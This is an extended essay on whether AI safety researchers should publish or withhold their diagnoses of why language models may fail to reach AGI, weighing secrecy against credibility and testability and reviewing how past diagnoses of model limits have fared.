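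The company based these rules partly on arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 4 per cent. Five people at 95 per cent each would have a 77 per cent chance. The percentages are illustrative and assume that each person's reliability is independent of everyone else's, but they show why such circles have to be small.

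*My Mental Model of Infohazards* goes further, claiming that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everyone. But if somebody else is going to publish the diagnosis in 18 months, the researcher's circle has to keep it secret only until then, so the number who know doesn't have to be stable indefinitely. Conjecture makes the related point that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years.

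A researcher who had worked under one of MIRI's confidentiality arrangements later roughly estimated the risk that had worried his team, which was that a way of thinking would spread from MIRI through other alignment researchers to OpenAI. He gave a 15 per cent chance that it was useful for capabilities at all. If it was, he gave a 15 per cent chance that it would spread even if the team was careful, and a 50 per cent chance if they talked to lots of people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2 per cent if they were careful and 8 per cent if they talked widely. Earlier he would have put the chance that it was useful at 45 per cent, which would triple both figures. He came to think that the team should have shared more.

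Small groups give poorer feedback. Beren expects a trusted group to become overloaded with requests to judge hazardous ideas, and doubts that a field's early prominent figures will produce most of its insights. Conjecture concedes that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", and that such ideas are valuable only when shared. The person who remembers why an idea failed may also be a capabilities researcher, whom someone proposing it would least want to tell.

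The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret, but a physicist with a bad idea had plenty of colleagues who could tell him so. One commenter points out that the project employed a sizeable fraction of the Western world's physicists, and that its scientific leaders strongly opposed need-to-know rules. It also did a poor job of keeping everything secret. By contrast, a former MIRI researcher described a rule there against even asking colleagues what they were working on. Staff were supposed to go through an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Others defended such restrictions as normal practice in military and intelligence work, where organisations must assume that some people will make mistakes.

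To check a single diagnosis, a researcher may not need an institution. Two or three readers who know the experimental literature could tell her whether someone has already tried the idea, and might find an obvious error, with a fairly small risk of a leak. But they can't show her reasons to the forecasters and legislators who would need them. If all her readers share her assumptions, their agreement should not make her much more confident.

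## Stating the conclusion while withholding the mechanism

A researcher may want forecasters and legislators to plan for language models stalling, but not want to help the labs get past the stall. She can then publish her conclusion and withhold the mechanism. Many doubters do some version of this, though they differ in how much they disclose and often reveal more than the conclusion.

### Where two doubters stopped

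In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI. In a comment underneath, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that someone could rig up a dangerous system out of language models anyway. He expected somebody to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, after which, by default, everyone would die within a year. He said only that this approach might be a slight tweak to the language-model architecture or something completely new, and that it might come from a major lab or a start-up. Someone trying to build AGI could learn almost nothing from that description, because it covers nearly everything they might try.

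He said more about why present models fall short. In his view, they are competent only at separate problems whose solutions were in the training data, and at a small range of variations on each. A model can therefore succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one, even if any person who could do the first could also do the second. He added that real agency means staying on course when a task no longer fits the templates a model has memorised, and that models were still terrible at this. He gave part of the mechanism by describing the missing ability, but he did not say what developers would have to change.

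Ruthenis was already thinking about hazards when he posted this. Six months later, he recalled deciding that it was probably okay and that barely anyone would read it anyway. The post received about 400 karma, the forum's voting score, and he had "mixed feelings" about that. An author who relies on obscurity has to decide whether to publish before knowing how many people will read the post.

Ruthenis disclosed less in an earlier discussion about whether a language model could become a general intelligence by reasoning step by step in text, inside software that calls it repeatedly. He expected this to need so much computing power that a new architecture would get there first. He called that a hunch, based partly on the repeated failures of early attempts such as AutoGPT, a program that set a language model to pursue goals by itself. He also had "private musings" about how such an AGI would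 work, "which I won’t share, for obvious reasons". Readers could judge the failures for themselves, but they could not tell how much of the hunch rested on the musings.

Byrnes once declined to give any argument for his doubts about language models, but his later *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a detailed mechanism for one failure. Developers train a model to imitate people, who learn as they go, and then freeze its weights. The frozen model would have to use only its temporary activity to reproduce what a learner achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. Byrnes thinks this can't work in practice.

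Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Developers train a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Each time it produces a word, it has to make sense of the textbooks and its own notes afresh, in a fixed number of layers. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks there are too few layers for all the steps. A student with the same books would take weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so page 50 would make sense by the time she reached it.

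Byrnes said he was not commenting on whether developers could turn the later stages of training into real continual learning, although he believed they could not. When a reader sketched a way of doing it, he replied that this was out of scope. He gave no safety reason there, and authors also set such limits to keep an argument manageable, so this may not be deliberate secrecy, though a builder gets the same information either way.

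Other commenters were less careful. The reader with the sketch said he wanted to limit how far he went in brainstorming capabilities improvements, then repeated his "obvious approach" of letting the model learn something in context and training it on the result so that it no longer needs the context. Someone else linked to a published method for writing new information quickly into a model's weights, though Byrnes did not think it counted as real continual learning. Neither suggestion was secret, but they show that an author who explains a failure in public can't control how far her readers will go in suggesting fixes.

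### Sutskever's commercial parallel

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that has raised $3 billion and about which little else is known, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In that interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked him how people learn so well and how developers would have to rethink training to match them. Sutskever said he had a lot of opinions on the question but that, unfortunately, "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely, and this is one of them".

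Sutskever had already disclosed enough for a competitor who believed him to drop some lines of research and prioritise others. He thinks models are dramatically worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations, and that making them 100 times larger would not transform them. People learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He infers that their advantage is probably some fundamental principle of learning rather than inherited knowledge. He expects value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it ends, to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he thinks developers could achieve the same things more slowly without them. He also doubts that anyone needs the largest computers to prove a new idea.

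He gave only "circumstances" as the reason for his reticence, so a commercial motive is an inference, but a plausible one. His company had been raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, and he says its technical approach is what mainly distinguishes it from its rivals. The alignment researcher Daniel Tan guessed in May 2026 that the labs also withhold some of their alignment science because it is too closely related to their capabilities secrets.

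A founder and a safety researcher can both say they are withholding an idea, but for opposite reasons. Sutskever is keeping his principle from competitors while his own company works on it, whereas Ruthenis would like nobody to work on his. The founder also benefits from announcing a secret, since investors may pay for it. The safety researcher gets no such benefit, and her announcement could prompt others to look for the idea.

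### What a builder learns from a bare conclusion

Suppose a researcher at a lab has listed 16 directions that might supply the missing idea. She thinks exactly one is right and considers them all equally likely. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so she needs four bits to get from 16 directions to one. A credible statement that narrows the list to four directions gives her two of those bits, and one that names the right direction gives her all four.

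The first two bits save much more time than the last two. If her team tries the directions one at a time in random order and spends six months on each, it will need 8.5 attempts on average to find the right one among 16, or just over four years. With four directions, it will need 2.5 attempts on average, or 15 months. If someone names the answer, it will need one attempt, or six months. The hint therefore saves three years, and naming the answer saves only another nine months. A lab that could afford 16 teams at once would finish in six months regardless, so the hint would save it money but no time.

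All 16 directions may already be in print, in which case the hint is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it draws attention to ideas that are already public. One advocate of strict secrecy argues that even if secrecy is 85 per cent lost, people should avoid raising that to 87 per cent. In the example, the added attention makes a difference of three years.

"Language models will not reach AGI" is usually a weaker hint. If scaling is one of the 16 equally likely directions, ruling it out leaves 15 and saves less than a tenth of a bit. But a lab may be much more confident in scaling. Suppose the researcher gives scaling a 90 per cent chance and divides the rest equally among the other 15 directions, or 1 in 150 each. If she then learns for certain that scaling fails, the chance she gives to the right direction rises tenfold, to 1 in 15, which saves 3.3 bits (one for each doubling).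 The more confident she was in scaling, the more the bare conclusion would help her, but the less likely she would be to believe it.

Her list is a simplification. Real directions overlap, and the answer may combine two of them or not be on the list at all. If it isn't on the list, a hint about the wrong 16 saves her no work.

Readers can also learn from who is speaking. Anyone curious about what Byrnes leaves out knows roughly where to look after his remark about theoretical neuroscience. Optimists give similar clues. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and that one of his researchers predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Some people online wondered whether Anthropic knew something that others didn't. A respected doubter who refuses to explain herself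 may prompt the same question, much as wartime physicists could wonder why foreign colleagues had stopped publishing.

### Why readers discount a conclusion without reasons

So far the lab researcher has believed everything she hears. Suppose instead she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the person naming the four directions knows anything, and that otherwise he is guessing at random. Her probability that the answer is among his four then rises only from 25 per cent to 32.5 per cent, and the hint saves her 0.4 bits instead of two. If he gave his reasons, she could check them and might be persuaded without trusting him at all.

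One reader who followed Byrnes's argument about layers wrote that he felt pretty convinced by it. Another reader, elsewhere, saw only Byrnes's unexplained belief that changes to later training would not produce real continual learning, and wrote, "Maybe he has good reason for that belief ..." Two comments are weak evidence, and others who read the full argument still disagreed with it. But a reader who sees no reasons can only go by the author's reputation, and most safety researchers have a much weaker reputation than Sutskever.

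Withholding the mechanism therefore protects the secret in two ways, because the lab gets less information and has less reason to believe what it does get. Unfortunately, the forecasters and legislators the author wanted to reach also have less reason to believe her.

### GPT-3 and the news that something works

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, is the usual example of how much people can learn from the fact that something works. Sutskever told Patel that researchers used to tinker with many methods, hoping for an interesting result. After GPT-3 and the scaling laws (formulas relating a model's size, data and computing power to its performance), "suddenly everyone realized we should scale". Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. Researchers hired to come up with something might produce nothing, but more data and computing power would reliably produce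 a better model.

Competitors, however, could see that GPT-3 worked and also knew roughly how, because it was a familiar kind of network, scaled up. A purer existence proof would be an AI that learns as people do, released by a company that explained nothing about it. Patel asked Sutskever whether such a product would make the method clear to everyone else. Sutskever thought it would not, "but it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information". Other companies would then try to work out how it was done.

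Saying that a method does not work normally conveys less information than saying that it does. If the lab researcher learns that direction seven fails, she still has 15 to try, whereas learning that it works would let her forget the other 15. Success is also easier to prove, because a single working model shows that a method can work, while a single failure may only mean that somebody did it badly. Nobody can test language models at every possible size to show that none becomes AGI. Sutskever says of AI in general that reading an essay about what it will do is "incomparable" with seeing an AI do it. People could try GPT-3 for themselves, but they can only read a claim that scaling will stall.

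A negative result about a method matters more when most researchers use that method. Sutskever says that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. If 90 per cent of research effort goes into scaling and a convincing negative result moves half of that elsewhere, the effort on everything else rises from 10 to 55 per cent. Unlike GPT-3, which drew researchers in one direction, this result would spread them over 15, most of them wrong, but the right one would still get far more attention than before.

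Someone who doubts that language models will lead to AGI reveals little by adding that some other way of building it must exist. Sutskever points out that the way people learn already proves such learning is possible, although he allows that human neurons may do more computing than scientists think, which would make it harder to copy. GPT-3 showed the labs that a particular method was worth paying for, which the human brain has never done.

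### Claims that nobody can check

In the comments on *A Bear Case*, a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, and he pointed to a list of observations. One commenter complained that the list amounted to waiting until language models were AGI, since a model that could solve coding or make human decision-makers superfluous would practically be AGI already. The commenter added that Ruthenis had named no serious intermediate steps. Another reader defended him, arguing that people had often wrongly assumed that tasks such as chess or the Turing test needed general intelligence, and that Ruthenis had avoided this mistake by choosing tests close to AGI itself. This reader admitted that, as a result, nobody may be able to tell that AGI is imminent until the last moment.

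Intermediate tests are easier to find when the mechanism is public. For example, Byrnes's linear algebra experiment would be expensive and nobody has run it, but it could produce evidence against his view long before AGI arrived. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't design such a test, because she doesn't know what the author thinks is going wrong inside the model.

Vague predictions also let an author take credit she hasn't earned. Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but added that it might take years. He also predicted important-looking breakthroughs that would prove to be "80% hot air/hype-generation". Nobody can score that prediction without first agreeing on what counts as hot air, and people will tend to decide that in favour of what they already believed. To his credit, he admitted to nagging doubts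 that he might be fooling himself.

Mistakes in a hidden mechanism can last for years. When a reader asked Byrnes whether his argument applied to models trained by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, he conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" and separated several claims he had conflated. Another reader proposed a more exact version of his conclusion, that transformers can't learn continually while running, even if developers train them on examples of continual learning. Both improvements came from strangers who had read the mechanism. In the same discussion, Byrnes said he believed that language models could not invent useful concepts and get them into their own weights unaided. When a reader asked why not, he declined to argue, saying that time would tell, and the belief got no comparable improvement.

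Ruthenis advertises on his profile that he pays people $5 to $100 for spotting holes in his alignment agenda or providing other useful information, but people can't claim this money for finding holes in reasoning he keeps private.

### Predictions, hashes and reviewers

A doubter can make up for some of this by publishing testable predictions in place of her reasons. A good prediction specifies a measure, a date, a threshold and a probability, so that people who disagree with her can agree on whether she was right. Betting on a prediction gives her a further reason to be honest. Cole Wyeth, from whom Ruthenis had adapted his picture of scattered points, bet on a measure of AI progress. He lost, offered to pay and announced that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not, though the bet wasn't his only reason. None of this required him to reveal a mechanism.

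A successful prediction supports the conclusion more than the mechanism, because many mechanisms could produce the same failure. To distinguish hers from the others, the author has to predict something that only hers implies, which reveals part of it. In 2026 Ruthenis argued that language models appear completely inept at conceptually new work. If so, he expects them to improve at it only as fast as labs can collect suitable data, for example by hiring scientists and teaching the models their taste in research. Outsiders can test this prediction if they agree on what counts as conceptually new, but a lab can also use it to decide what to measure and whom to hire.

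A *cryptographic commitment* lets the author prove later what she wrote today without showing it to anyone now. She uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make a second file that gives the same string.

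The researcher writes her diagnosis in a file, adds a long run of random characters, and posts the file's hash somewhere with a reliable date. Years later she publishes the whole file. Anyone can then compute its hash, and if that matches the one she posted, she must have had that exact text when she posted the hash. She needs the random characters because a short file would be easy to guess. If hers contained only the name of one of the 16 directions, a lab could hash all 16 names and see which one matched.

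A hash protects her claim to have been first, which may make it easier to stay silent. It doesn't help anyone who has to plan in the meantime, because they can't read the file or correct it. She could also cheat by posting 16 hashes, one for each direction, and later opening only the file that proved right. To prevent this, she would have to keep a public count of her commitments and promise to open them all by a certain date, which might arrive while the correct diagnosis was still dangerous.

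She could instead show the file to a *trusted reviewer*, who would check it for errors and publish a verdict without the reasons. The reviewer could also confirm that the file matches the posted hash, so she can't quietly replace it later. Of the three remedies, only this one lets someone correct the diagnosis while it is still secret. But it has the drawbacks of any small trusted circle, and everyone else has to take the verdict on trust.

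If the verdict convinces people, it will convince the labs as well. Suppose the person names four research directions, and the verdict raises the lab researcher's trust in that person from one in ten to one in two. The hint then saves her 1.3 bits instead of 0.4. A verdict on the conclusion alone is safer and may still serve a legislator, who may need to know that language models will probably stall but has little use for a list of research directions. How much safer it is depends on what the labs already believe. A fully convincing verdict that scaling will fail saves them one bit if they think it has an even chance of working, and 3.3 bits if they are 90 per cent sure it will work.

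## How often diagnoses of language-model limits have been right

Keeping a diagnosis secret protects nobody if the diagnosis is wrong. Critics have long explained what language models cannot do, and people can now check some of those explanations against later models.

A diagnosis of a language-model limit usually combines three claims: models fail at a certain task, more scaling will not fix the failure, and a particular mechanism causes it. Any one of these can be true without the others. The argument that publishing a diagnosis is hazardous depends mostly on how often critics get the mechanism right, because that is the most useful part to developers.

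Nobody has counted all the claims about language-model limits, and the famous ones are a poor sample because people remember confident predictions better than careful ones. The cases below therefore can't show how often such claims are right, but they suggest which kind is most likely to be wrong.

### The forecasts in *A Bear Case*

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He thought later models, up to GPT-6, would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps" and small conveniences. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, although METR later cut recent figures by up to 20 per cent.

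That is a large improvement, but the comparison skips GPT-4.5. Ruthenis was also forecasting what developers would get from a model 100 times larger than GPT-4, and he already suspected that OpenAI would instead use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing products. His forecast looks wrong about the GPT-5 that OpenAI released, but what he predicted about size alone remains untested because GPT-5 owed much to reinforcement learning.

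He also predicted that reinforcement learning would not carry over to subjects where answers are hard to check. The most striking results since then have been in mathematics and programming, where checking is relatively easy, so they hardly test this prediction. In autumn 2026 he still believed it, and suspected that such training might even damage some general abilities. The forecast is difficult to grade because it is hard to tell whether a model has improved in subjects where its answers are hard to check.

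He was roughly right to expect that models would probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added its hardest level in July 2025, after he wrote, and the best model at the time scored about 5 per cent on it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and that Epoch considered the level finished. This result came nine months after his date, but on harder problems than he had in mind. The delay does little to weaken his broader argument, because he had called the benchmark "not that difficult".

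The prediction that language models will not become autonomous engineers worth ten ordinary ones runs into the 2030s, so it can't be graded yet. But the person who made it also said that models were still as bad at staying on course through a complicated task as they had been in the GPT-3.5 era, and that their progress at this looked poor. METR's January figures gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models when he wrote, a time horizon of an hour. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks can reliably measure. Even some people who expected rapid progress underestimated it. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a prediction about time horizons that its forecaster made in January and thought clearly too conservative by early March.

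Ruthenis had already objected that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. That is a good reason not to equate METR's 16-hour figure with 16 hours of an engineer's ordinary work, but it doesn't explain why the figure grew sixteenfold on tasks that were tidy all along.

He later suggested that time horizons could show whether models were acquiring the general ability that people have or only imitating it. If they were acquiring it, he thought horizons would probably grow faster than exponentially. If they were only imitating it, horizons might stay on the same exponential trend for as long as developers kept adding resources. METR's January figures showed horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. This counts somewhat against him, but one speed-up doesn't establish that the doubling time will keep shrinking, and METR can no longer measure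 the best models well enough to settle the question.

### Solved mathematics and new ideas

Ruthenis did not expect longer reasoning to solve mathematics, but said that if it did, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences and his other predictions might be invalid.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations that carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The question was whether physically meaningful solutions always exist (Freiberger, 2026, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*). OpenAI claims to have shown that they can break down in finite time. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify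 the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

People disagree about how much of the idea was the model's own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before its researchers prompted the model. OpenAI admits that it began on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later realised was about the pair. If the rumour included the method, the result is still remarkable, but it is weaker evidence that models can find an approach themselves.

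Ruthenis assumed for the sake of argument that OpenAI's account was accurate, and still called the result "conceptually stale". He says AI has so far produced counterexamples and other constructions that take a lot of work to assemble but use known pieces in predictable ways. He argues that new insights can be small, so a model capable of them should have had a small one before it finished something as big as Navier–Stokes. Byrnes similarly says that when the best mathematicians do great work, their colleagues spend days or weeks learning new ways to think before they can follow it. He believes that experts with the right background can understand the models' results immediately.

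This limit is better defined than the one in *A Bear Case*, but also narrower. In 2025 Ruthenis thought models could solve little beyond close variations on problems in their training data. By late 2026 he accepted that current methods could lead to superhuman "workmanlike" mathematics. He may have learned from the evidence, or he may have moved the limit to the nearest thing models had not yet done. He concedes that new ideas might be ordinary work on a larger scale, and that "novel" and "stale" may not be quite the right categories.

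Mathematicians are divided too. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, expects AI to change mathematics irreversibly and says that colleagues who call it overhyped will soon look "hopelessly naïve", although he thinks the Navier–Stokes controversy helps their case for now. His forecast is about mathematical research, which could change completely without AGI. Mathematics is not solved, so Ruthenis's exception doesn't strictly apply. But he gave AI solving mathematics as a reason to distrust his other forecasts, and models have come much closer to doing so, which should make him less confident.

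### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its rivals

Ruthenis's forecasts mostly test claims about what scaling will achieve. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), is a better case for checking claims about a mechanism. It tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

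The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the models wrote less reasoning even though they had tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it went wrong around the fourth move of an 11-move version of River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people in a small boat. The researchers suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

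Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a serious mistake in Apple's test, which marked models as failing when they didn't solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Those puzzles have no solution. He also blamed limits on answer length for the failures on Tower of Hanoi, but the evidence for this is weaker. At his estimate of ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550. He acknowledged that the models failed well before the limit and argued that they were choosing to stop early. When he asked for a short program to print the moves, several models did very well with 15 disks, although he ran too few trials to support firm statistical conclusions.

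*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the failure remained when Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the full solution no longer mattered. In ten trials at each size, the model still struggled from about eight disks. When given only solvable versions of River Crossing, it reliably ferried 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. Apple had therefore found a real weakness in Tower of Hanoi but greatly exaggerated the weakness in River Crossing.

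The cause of that weakness is still in dispute. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject the idea that reasoning collapses and blame small errors in a model's attention layers. Yann LeCun popularised a simpler error-based argument in lectures in 2023. If a model has a fixed and independent chance r of going wrong at each step, it completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Raju and Netrapalli found that this formula fits the data badly. They argue that the same slightly wrong settings affect every step, so the errors are related and build up, and the model answers correctly until the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

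The theory predicts accuracy from the length of the task (c), a noise rate (r) and the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. With two directions, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were the same, it would be 80 per cent at length 50 and 40 per cent at length 200. Accuracy falls much more steeply when errors are related, which can look like a collapse of reasoning even though the model works in the same way throughout. In tests with about 200,000 prompts, eight tasks and three models, the formula usually fitted well but failed completely in one case.

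Other papers explain failures on long tasks differently. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes them to short-sightedness. A model that reasons step by step makes an early choice that looks good at the time but does increasing damage as the task continues. Making the model compare whole sequences of moves in advance helps considerably. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and another of Apple's puzzles, emphasises that models cannot recover from a mistake.

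These explanations may all be partly true, but they imply different repairs, such as making attention more precise, having the model look further ahead, or teaching it to notice and undo mistakes. Someone who secretly held any of these theories in June 2025 would have had good evidence that the failure was real but very little evidence that her theory explained it.

LeCun's simple formula did badly, and models now complete far longer tasks than they did in 2023. But he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026), and he may be right for a reason other than the formula.

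### What counts as being right

Developers can sometimes work around a model's limitation without removing it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides the Tower of Hanoi puzzle among many separate calls to a language model. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A single model that made one error per 1,000 moves would have only about a 36 per cent chance of finishing ten disks, and practically no chance of finishing 20. The claim that a language model cannot carry out a million steps is therefore right about a single model, but wrong if it is meant to cover systems built from language models.

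A new training method can also make it hard to judge whether a diagnosis was right. In 2023 Jessica Taylor considered a word puzzle that asked for a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions. She thought that models might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. *2025 in AI predictions* records that she later marked this prediction false, saying she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. A more lenient scorer could have marked it correct, because developers had needed a new kind of training and not just a bigger model.

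Reasoning models would support a researcher's diagnosis if she had said that predicting text would never be enough and that models needed practice at working through problems, but they would refute it if she had said that language models could never do the task. In either case, scaling has not stalled if reinforcement learning removes the failure.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, says in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions about 2025 were correct. He then predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Predicting that something very difficult won't happen within a year or two is usually safe, and a correct prediction is little evidence of why it hasn't happened. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, summarises a larger analysis of 2,218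 testable claims from Marcus's posts between 2022 and 2026. Even a careful count of correct forecasts about products can't show whether a diagnosis has the mechanism right.

Marcus also favours neurosymbolic AI, a hybrid of neural networks and older, rule-based methods, and says it is starting to rise. When a language model solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program, his supporters can say it used a classical method, while his opponents can still count it as a language model solving the puzzle. Apple's researchers didn't allow programs, because they wanted to test whether models could follow the steps themselves. For someone worried about what AI systems will be able to do, whether a model can solve the puzzle with a program matters more.

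Some definitions of AGI make it almost impossible to refute the claim that language models can't reach it. Ruthenis says that language models might conceivably become able to wipe out humanity and still not be AGI, because they would only approximate the correct algorithm for general intelligence, as a formula can approximate a mathematical function. A reader objected that the definition should depend on what a system can do, not on how it works inside. Ruthenis answered that approximations could fail in different ways, which is worth knowing. But if scaling produced a system that could do all human cognitive work, nobody would need the idea he thinks is missing to build such a system, whether or not he called it AGI.

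Sceptics also find it hard to say in advance what would prove them wrong. One suggested removing every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and seeing whether it could learn the subject from a few examples. A reader later said that a good reasoning model might well manage this, and the sceptic replied that he wouldn't be very surprised either and that his example had been confused. Byrnes says he struggles to turn his theory of language models' limits into practical predictions. He wrote down no forecasts in 2021 about how far models would get in mathematics or hacking, and suspects he would have done badly if he had.

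### Whether anyone can know yet

A commenter once told Byrnes that no one could know the outcome of scaling in advance. The commenter thought language models might well fall short of AGI, but doubted that anything he could study today should make him confident of it. He thought developers might, within a few years, train a model with 10²⁹ arithmetic operations that was clunky and wasteful but just good enough to invent a better kind of AI a year or two later. He could find no argument that ruled this out.

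Byrnes expects language models to stall, though he is less confident of this than critics such as LeCun and Marcus. He again declined to argue the point. He said that many alignment researchers give at least a 10 per cent chance that AGI will come from something other than language models, and that this is enough to justify planning for it.

His answer is enough to justify planning, because a researcher can prepare for a stall without knowing that it will happen. But it doesn't answer the commenter's question about what evidence should change his mind. That evidence might exist and be private, but the public discussion would look the same if the private arguments were bad.

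Anyone with a seemingly conclusive private argument about language models' limits has reason to doubt it, because specialists who had followed mathematical AI closely were much less certain. After AI systems did very well at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt listed what might still prevent them from doing good research on their own: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Willison (2025) quotes him as adding that he did not know for sure, and that developers might soon solve some of these problems or might already have done so. Such a list is hard to prove wrong, but it accurately reflects how many explanations fitted the evidence.

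### Confidence in a mechanism and the effects of a mistake

The researcher in the hazard argument should be much less confident in her mechanism than in her conclusion. Language models can stall for many reasons, and her conclusion holds if any of them is true, but her mechanism has to be the right explanation. After more than a year of public experiments, researchers still disagree about why models fail at a child's puzzle.

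Suppose she thinks language models have a 60 per cent chance of stalling and that, if they do, her mechanism has a 30 per cent chance of being accurate enough for someone to build on. The first premise of the hazard argument then has an 18 per cent chance of being true. If the other four premises each keep the 80 per cent chance used earlier, the chance that all five hold falls from about 33 per cent to about 7 per cent. This makes the drawbacks of withholding the diagnosis harder to dismiss.

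To raise her 30 per cent by much, she needs a test that distinguishes her mechanism from its rivals. Raju and Netrapalli had one, because their theory and LeCun's simpler formula predicted different shapes for the fall in accuracy. If she can't run such a test, she should say that her mechanism is untested.

Publishing a diagnosis that gets the mechanism wrong can mislead other readers as well as capabilities researchers. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered *The Illusion of Thinking*, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe critics treating it as conclusive evidence that the models could not really reason. A legislator who believed that might have overestimated the time left to prepare.

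A wrong explanation of a real failure can also help the labs. Apple's puzzles gave other researchers a convenient test. Raju and Netrapalli showed how to write prompts that reduce errors, and work on the million-step system used the Tower of Hanoi to develop methods intended for much longer tasks. Neither project depended on Apple's explanation being right. The researcher therefore can't assume that publishing is safe just because she is probably wrong about the cause. If few people have noticed the failure, a clear way to measure it may be more useful to a builder than her theory.

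## Whether frontier labs already know the limitations critics identify

If the researcher's mechanism holds up in testing, publishing it still brings AGI no closer when the people who could use it already have it. Arguments about whether they do tend to stall over what "know" means. Everyone who trains language models knows that the finished product doesn't learn from its users, but she can't infer from this that any of them knows why, or what to do about it.

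### Four levels of knowing

A lab is *aware* of a criticism if even one employee has read it. It is *convinced* if the people who choose its research think the limitation is in the way of AGI and that scaling won't remove it. It can also be *funding* work on the limitation, or it can *hold the correct explanation* of the cause.

What a lab would gain from a published diagnosis depends on whether it already takes the limitation seriously. A good argument could convince a lab that knows about the limitation but doubts that it matters, even if the argument contains no technical idea. A lab with 20 people already working on the problem doesn't need that argument, but a correct account of the mechanism might save them years if they are working from a wrong one.

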